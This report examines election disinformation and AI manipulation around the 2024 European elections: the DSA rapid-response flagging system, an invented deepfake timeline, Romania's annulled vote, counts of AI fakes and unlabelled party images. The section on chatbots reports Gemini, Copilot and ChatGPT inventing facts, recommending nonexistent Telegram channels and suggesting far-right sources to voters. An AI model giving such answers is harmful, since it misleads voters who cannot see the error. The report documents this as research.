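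*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger dataset of 1.58 billion moderation actions, which eight large platforms had reported over eight months around the vote. It found no significant change in how the platforms enforced their rules. This is hard to reconcile with a broad change in moderation for the election, although a steady total could conceal the work of a small, well-run election team.

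The platforms answered every flag but left many debunked posts alone, partly because the two tasks differ in scale. Eighteen notifications in a month are few enough for a specialist to read each one. Meta alone reported adding misinformation labels to more than 11.3 million pieces of content in the EU around the time of the vote, which only software can do.

The cases were also different. Science Feedback chose material that was likely to break a platform's rules or the law, while many of the posts in the Maldita.es sample were false but permitted. Some of the flagged posts would probably have been removed even without a flag, so the difference between 15 out of 18 and 55% doesn't show how much a flag raises the chance of action.

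Finally, the organisation that sent a notification would meet the platform again in the Code's working groups and would report publicly on what happened, so the platform had a good reason to answer. Platforms face no such pressure over an ordinary post in Latvian that a fact-checker has debunked on its own website.

EDMO thinks disinformation works mainly by constantly repeating the same stories, few of which are remarkable on their own. If so, even a perfect emergency channel would miss most of the problem. Science Feedback likewise calls the system an extremely useful complement to sustained action, but not a substitute for it.

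### A worked example: a fake recording two days before the vote

Fact-checkers worried most about a fake AI-generated recording appearing just before the vote, as had happened in Slovakia. EDMO's *EU Elections Disinfo Bulletin* (2024), published on the eve of the European elections, recalled that such a recording had circulated a few days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, the politician Michal Šimečka appeared to talk about rigging the vote. Ordinary listeners find such audio hard to recognise as fake, and it can spread faster than anyone can debunk it. EDMO's account does not show that the recording changed the result.

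The following case is invented, including all the times. A country votes on Sunday 9 June. On the Friday evening before the vote, a recording appears in which a candidate seems to discuss buying votes.

| Time | What happens | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | An anonymous channel on a messaging app posts the clip, and users copy it to Facebook, TikTok and X | Fact-checkers cannot see private groups |
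| Friday, 21:00 | A fact-checker notices the clip on TikTok | It is Friday evening and few staff are working |
| Friday, 22:00 | The candidate says the recording is fake | A politician might also deny a real one |
| Saturday, 11:00 | Three audio experts agree that it is almost certainly AI-generated | The experts are volunteers, and the clip is short and noisy |
| Saturday, 11:30 | The fact-checker reports the clip with the ordinary tools, then notifies Meta and TikTok through the system and writes to X separately | Each company needs its own message |
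| Saturday, 16:00 | TikTok removes the clip | A reviewer who speaks the language has to listen to it |
| Saturday, 20:00 | Meta labels the clip but leaves it up | Staff discuss whether it breaks the rules |
| Sunday, 08:00 | Polls open, with copies still circulating on X and the messaging app | X has not replied, and the app has not signed the Code |

In this version, 17 and a half hours pass before anyone notifies a platform, and TikTok then takes four and a half hours to act. Real cases would differ, but verification is likely to take a large share of the time whenever the fake is audio. The pool of experts was a sensible response to that delay. EDMO's regular bulletin would not have helped, because the next issue was due on Monday, after the polls had closed.

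TikTok and Meta could reasonably reach different decisions because each applies its own policy. In 2024, TikTok reported banning some kinds of AI-generated content about public figures, while Meta reported putting more prominent labels on altered content that was particularly likely to mislead the public. The fact-checker can dispute either company's decision but cannot overrule it.

Notifying the platforms on Friday night, with a clear statement that verification was still under way, could save time. The published rules don't require a finished fact-check, and the platforms could limit the clip's spread while the experts worked. But if the recording turned out to be real, the platforms would have suppressed true and important information about a candidate just before the vote. They should therefore decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for each measure and how quickly they will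 reverse a mistake.

Delays over who may flag are much easier to deal with. If the fact-checker in this example had not signed the Code, it would have had to find a signatory on a Saturday morning. The European Board for Digital Services recommends in its toolkit that national coordinators help the relevant organisations join the main escalation channels before an election.

### France, Romania and the new code of conduct

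The system was due to close soon after the European elections, but France then called early parliamentary elections. The platforms and civil society groups agreed with the Commission to keep it running for that campaign. Democracy Reporting International's fourth report on suspicious TikTok accounts, dated 4 July, was about the French vote.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate few had taken seriously, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after his support surged on TikTok. Romania's authorities then released intelligence documents describing a coordinated online campaign in his favour. Shortly afterwards, on 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, two days before the planned run-off. Later that month the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks.

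The Code of Practice on Disinformation's *Romania Elections 2024* page records that the signatories had activated the Rapid Response System for Romania, but it doesn't give the number of flags or their outcomes. It is therefore unclear from the page whether anyone flagged the accounts promoting Georgescu before the first round and, if so, how TikTok responded. A review of the Romanian election should start with those two questions, because the answers would show whether the failure was in noticing the campaign or in acting on a warning.

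The system did not prevent the crisis. The signatories had built it for urgent cases that an outside group can identify and describe. A coordinated campaign may consist of thousands of posts that look harmless individually, and the platform is far better placed than outsiders to tell whether the accounts behind them are working together. Flaggers can report a trend or a batch of accounts, as Democracy Reporting International did, but they first have to find it with much less data than the platform has.

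In July 2024 the Board called for the Code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, as Kroet reported. In the European Commission's *Online platforms report on measures to protect European election integrity* (2024), Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, urged the signatories to move quickly. The Commission and the Board endorsed the conversion in February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July that year, giving the Code a firmer legal basis. The Commission and the Board also encouraged the platforms to finish the Rapid Response System promptly and extend it to all national elections and to crises, according to ANCOM, Romania's Digital Services Coordinator. The signatories now say they activate it for every national and European election.

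Joining the code remains voluntary. The main change for a very large platform that signs is that the independent auditors who check its DSA compliance each year must also check whether it keeps its commitments under the code. These audits could eventually produce the missing response times if auditors ask for them, but the platform still decides what to do about a flag.

X stayed outside the new code after the conversion. The DSA still requires it to reduce election risks, but it has not promised to answer fact-checkers through the system.

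The signatories used the system again for Germany's election in February 2025. Democracy Reporting International also continued its work on TikTok. Its *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) counts 735 suspicious political accounts across five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them, a much higher rate than for the 116 accounts in September 2024. The group's main complaint is that TikTok acts on these accounts only when someone reports them, rather than looking for them itself.

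## How much AI manipulation was found, and why so little

Before the vote, fact-checkers and officials expected AI manipulation to be a problem. EDMO's *Systemic Vulnerabilities, MIL, Disinformation Threats* (2024) called AI-generated content, including deepfakes, an "unprecedented challenge", while noting that its use did not yet seem pervasive. Researchers counted few cases during and after the campaign, but they counted different things, and some kinds of AI use barely appear in any of their counts.

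### What each group counted

The most quoted figure is EDMO's estimate that 4% of the fact-checking articles published in May 2024 dealt with AI-generated content. It comes from a monthly questionnaire that EDMO sends its fact-checking organisations about the articles they have published. According to EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024), 34 organisations published 1,643 such articles that month, of which 59 (3.6%, before rounding) dealt with AI-generated content. The share had been about 5% in the preceding months.

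The 59 articles are only a rough measure of AI manipulation in the election, because they covered every subject, not only the election. EDMO also counted 250 articles about the EU, but did not report how many of them involved AI. Several of the 59 may be about the same fake, since fact-checkers in different countries can each write about one video. The count also stopped on 31 May, so it left out the last week before the vote, when fact-checkers most feared a damaging deepfake. The only evidence for that week is the finding of EDMO's task force that no major incident occurred.

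Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, looked for AI disinformation and deepfakes that had gone viral. They found 11 cases in the European and French parliamentary elections combined and 16 in the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). A study published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, used press coverage instead. The study reviewed 482 news articles about France from 1 January to 12 July 2024, a period that included both of the country's elections that summer, and identified 14 cases of AI use.

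The European Commission concluded in an October 2024 memo that AI "does not seem to have been used to a large extent". The memo drew on EDMO, the platforms, national authorities and civil society groups. With limited exceptions, highly manipulative deepfakes were not prominent. The Commission found more "shallowfakes", which put a misleading caption on a picture of a politician or event, and "cheapfakes", in which the manipulation is rather obvious. People can make both without AI.

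The European Commission's report of June 2025 repeated these findings almost word for word. It used the same EDMO figure and cited the Commission's own memo on deepfakes, so it is not independent confirmation. The longer staff document behind the report, which the Council of the European Union circulated, describes two deepfakes: an audio recording that targeted a political leader and a satirical video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to announce a ban on the far-right party AfD. Both examples come from a white paper from February 2024, four months before the election, so they are little evidence of what happened during the campaign itself.

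The same document also cites election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who reported disinformation across member states, including deepfake videos that discredited politicians. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission, since deepfakes could have appeared in many countries and still been few.

### Small gains for foreign operations

Doppelganger, the best-known Russian operation of the campaign, copies the websites of real news outlets and uses fake accounts to send readers to the copies. The EU's diplomatic service found that it had impersonated seven real outlets and used 47 invented ones to spread material about the elections. Researchers also found more than 1,200 posts on X in June that seemed to belong to the operation and had over four million views in total.

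Its operators bought several OpenAI accounts through five email addresses and used them to write and edit content, alongside manual methods. According to the European Commission's memo, Meta thought that AI had given Russian operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". OpenAI saw no sign that its tools had meaningfully increased such operations' audiences, and Microsoft also judged AI's impact low. These companies can see account data that outsiders cannot, but they also make AI tools and have an interest in how the impact of AI is judged. OpenAI's report came out on 30 May and the press reported Microsoft's view on 3 June, both before polling began.

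Operations that gained little from AI could still be large. The EU's diplomatic service detected 42 incidents linked to Russia around the elections, with a peak between 6 and 9 June. Readers also couldn't see much of the AI use that the companies described, such as generating comments, translations, website tags and invented journalists. A fact-checker can check a false article's claims but usually can't tell whether a chatbot translated it. CopyCop, another operation with Russian links, reportedly used AI more visibly, spreading YouTube videos with AI-generated faces and voices that impersonated French and EU leaders.

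### Parties and their unlabelled images

Political parties used AI more openly, though mostly without disclosing it. The research groups DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics collected 131 instances of unlabelled AI content from five parties in France, Belgium and Italy. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) reports 51 AI-generated images from French parties. According to Euronews, the study covered the pages of 31 parties from 1 May to 28 June, so the 51 include images from the French parliamentary campaign that followed the European vote. The two collections may overlap, so adding them could count some images twice.

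On 9 April 2024, ten European political parties signed a voluntary code of conduct that allowed AI-generated content only if it was clearly labelled. One of them was Identity and Democracy, a far-right alliance that included France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) traces dozens of the alliance's AI images back to autumn 2023 and finds a label on only one.

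AI Forensics found that neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the 51 images, although the election guidelines recommended labels for deepfakes and simple tools for labelling other AI content. Many party images were not deepfakes of a real person or event. One, of a soldier with a rifle in front of an EU flag, was an illustration that a party could have hired someone to draw. Other images are harder to excuse, such as one of bearded men burning Dante's *Divine Comedy*, posted by Matteo Salvini, Lega's leader and Italy's deputy prime minister. It accompanied allegations that Muslim children had refused to study Dante at school.

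The number of images is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. The most viewed post in one Rassemblement National campaign on X had just over 7,000 views, while Salvini's AI-generated picture of a pregnant man had 612,000. Lega's advertisements with AI images reached an estimated three million users of Meta's services.

Asking the parties whether they had used AI did not help much. In its memo, the Commission reported that most of the parties it surveyed had said or implied that they had not. In its later staff document, however, the Commission wrote that most of the national parties had given no details on their use of such technologies. Some of the parties that appeared to deny using AI may therefore not have addressed the question.

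### Chatbots that misinformed voters

Voters could also get false information from a chatbot without anyone trying to deceive them. Correctiv, a German investigative and fact-checking organisation, and Democracy Reporting International tested Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT with questions about the elections. The chatbots invented information, recommended Telegram channels that did not exist and gave wrong details about candidates. In Correctiv's test, none of them correctly named Germany's leading candidates, and in some cases they suggested content from far-right sources. Later tests found that the chatbots' safeguards had improved somewhat but were inconsistent between models and languages.

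EDMO's 4% would include hardly any of these errors, because a chatbot gives its answer to one user and there is no post for a fact-checker to find. The user may never learn that the answer was wrong. No one has published an estimate of how many voters received such answers, so the problem could have been anything from trivial to the most common AI problem of the campaign.

### What the numbers miss

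Fact-checkers have to choose which stories to check, and in 2024 some attackers tried to influence that choice. In the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, accounts and email senders asked some 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations to look into fake content. Fact-checkers responded with more than 250 articles, which publicised the fakes and took time away from other work. Through these articles, the attackers also influenced the statistics on disinformation.

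Detection is a further weakness, especially for short texts and audio, and researchers cannot see most private messages.

Even a complete list of fakes would not show whether they changed any votes. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that fakes meaningfully affected election results in 2024. He gave two main reasons: there was little misleading AI content compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. His explanation seems plausible, but showing that few fakes went viral is much easier than showing that none of them mattered in a close contest.

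Stockwell also described harms that a count of fakes does not capture, such as some users no longer being able to tell whether election material was real. The Commission's memo warns of a related problem, the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss genuine content as fake.

### The Board's verdict

In its post-election report, published on 29 July 2024, the European Board for Digital Services found that no major or systemic incident had disrupted the elections. Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report* (2024) credits the report to the European Data Protection Board, a different body.

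The Board was less consistent about the reason. As quoted in Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024), it first called it "possible" that growing awareness and strong readiness "could have deterred malicious actors". It then wrote that no major incidents had been reported "probably through this high level of preparedness". In the passage that Kroet quoted, it no longer hedged, saying that the preparations and coordinated response had "paid off". In its notice on the report, the European Commission bases this conclusion on the lack of a major incident.

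A quiet election is weak evidence that the preparation worked, because it would also have been quiet if nobody had planned a major attack. The Board was not a neutral judge either, since its members and the Commission, which helped to prepare the report, had done much of the election preparation themselves.

### Did readiness deter attackers?

Russian activity increased as the vote approached and peaked on the polling days, which suggests that the preparation did not deter foreign attackers. Between 20 and 26 March, the week in which the Commission approved its guidelines, a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda became active in 19 more EU countries. Identity and Democracy also posted unlabelled AI images despite having signed a promise not to.

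The DSA does not apply in Britain, yet the Turing researchers found only 16 viral cases in its general election, so a low count was possible without the EU's preparation. The count for the whole EU was lower still, at 11. That may be because the preparation worked, or because British researchers were better at finding fakes in English. The large platforms also operate in both places, and the numbers are too small to show whether the preparation made a difference.

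It also remains unclear whether and how platforms adjust their moderation to major political events, as Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Transparency Falls Short*. Their earlier study found no significant change around the June 2024 elections.

Deterrence may still have worked in a narrower way, if someone considered releasing a spectacular deepfake in the last days and decided that fact-checkers and platforms would expose it too quickly. The best evidence for this would be a record of an abandoned plan. Internal documents from the Social Design Agency, the Russian company behind Doppelganger, have become public, but the Commission's memo cites them as evidence of who was responsible for the operations, not as evidence that anyone had called one off.

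### Weak tools and cheaper alternatives

EDMO instead pointed to the limits of the technology available at the time. It had predicted before the vote that these limits would keep AI-generated content from circulating on a massive scale. Because that prediction came true, its explanation deserves more weight than one proposed afterwards.

Later events also support EDMO. In October 2025 AI-generated content reached a record share of fact-checks, which EDMO (2026) linked to the launch of several new generative AI tools that year. EDMO (2026) reported another record for December in the French edition of its monthly brief. The latest figure is in EDMO's July 2026 report (EDMO, 2026).

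| Period | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI-generated content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,643 | 59 | 4% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| July 2026 report | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The share roughly quadrupled in two years, while the DSA stayed in force and the Code of Practice gained a firmer legal basis. This counts against the idea that readiness was keeping AI fakes down. But the figures cover all subjects, so they show that AI fakes in general became much more common, not that election fakes increased at the same rate. EDMO thinks the latest rise was probably due to AI-generated clips of football fans, often sexualised, during the men's World Cup. Fact-checkers may also have become better at recognising AI content, or more interested in it.

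Technical limits can't be the whole explanation, because people could already make convincing fake audio in 2023, as the Slovak case had shown. People spreading false stories also had little need for AI. In Hungary, someone circulated a real photograph of an information panel on a public toilet and claimed that the toilet had cost 268 million forints, which was the cost of the whole project. Hackers broke into the Polish Press Agency's website in May and published a false report that Poland would mobilise men to go to Ukraine. One of the most widespread false stories in the EU that month could be told in a single sentence, which was that the wife of the man who shot Robert Fico was a Ukrainian refugee.

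The limits of AI tools and the appeal of simpler methods are parts of the same explanation. People who spread disinformation have little reason to spend hours on a deepfake if a real photograph with a false caption works as well. When AI tools become cheaper and better, they have more reason to use them. Of the explanations offered, this one best fits both the low numbers of 2024 and the later rise.

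### Could everyone have missed it?

Researchers missed some AI use during the campaign. In October 2024, OpenAI described an operation it called A2Z, which seems to have used AI to write social media comments and design images, probably for commercial reasons. Some of its fake personas reportedly supported right-wing parties in France. Other such operations may never have been discovered, so there was probably much more AI-written text than researchers counted.

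It is much less likely that everyone missed a major deepfake, because a fake has to reach many people to influence a national campaign, and the candidate it targets has every reason to complain. A fake that spread only in private groups in one region could have escaped attention, though. Poor detection can therefore explain some of the low numbers, but probably not the absence of a large public scandal.

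### Too much alarm or too little?

Brussels Signal took the Board's findings as proof that the EU had hyped the threat. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, took a similar but milder view, concluding that AI-enabled disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Exaggeration also does harm. Stockwell describes a British candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. Rumours spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse.

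The most dramatic forecasts failed, as critics say, but a warning can be reasonable even if the worst does not happen, and the Doppelganger campaign was real. The EU's cybersecurity agency thought that some attackers were experimenting with AI in 2024 to see how they could exploit it. If so, the number of cases was low partly because these attackers were still learning to use AI.

Others saw little reason for the Board's satisfaction. AI Forensics argued that the unlabelled party images showed a need for stricter moderation and stronger EU-wide rules. Quaritsch points out that gaps in transparency still make it hard to evaluate what platforms do to protect elections, which would make it too early to announce that the preparations had paid off. This criticism seems stronger than the complaint about hype, because the Commission and the Board could have fixed the problem by publishing more evidence.

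### Campaigning with AI since 2024

AI Forensics repeated its French study for the municipal elections of March 2026, collecting posts from the official accounts of competing parties on five platforms between 14 January and 14 March. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the parties' AI-generated content still has no label, even where the image contains a watermark that a platform could detect. AI is increasingly replacing campaign material made by people, and parties now use it for cartoon-like pictures as well as realistic ones. The right and far right still use it most, but AI Forensics also names Renaissance, President Emmanuel Macron's party, which had been a target of AI images in 2024. The researchers chose their parties differently this time, so the two studies are better for comparing practices than totals.

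The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In the first ten days of a monitoring project in early 2026, Dutch researchers flagged 192 campaign posts with AI-generated visuals, and 90% of the AI content had no label or disclosure. The 2024 joint collection found 131 unlabelled instances in three countries. The two projects used different methods, but AI images have become an ordinary campaign tool in at least some countries.

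In Hungary's 2026 election, the governing party Fidesz relied heavily on emotionally charged AI-generated content but still lost. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* nevertheless predicts that campaigners will use similar tactics again and that illiberal leaders in other countries could copy them.
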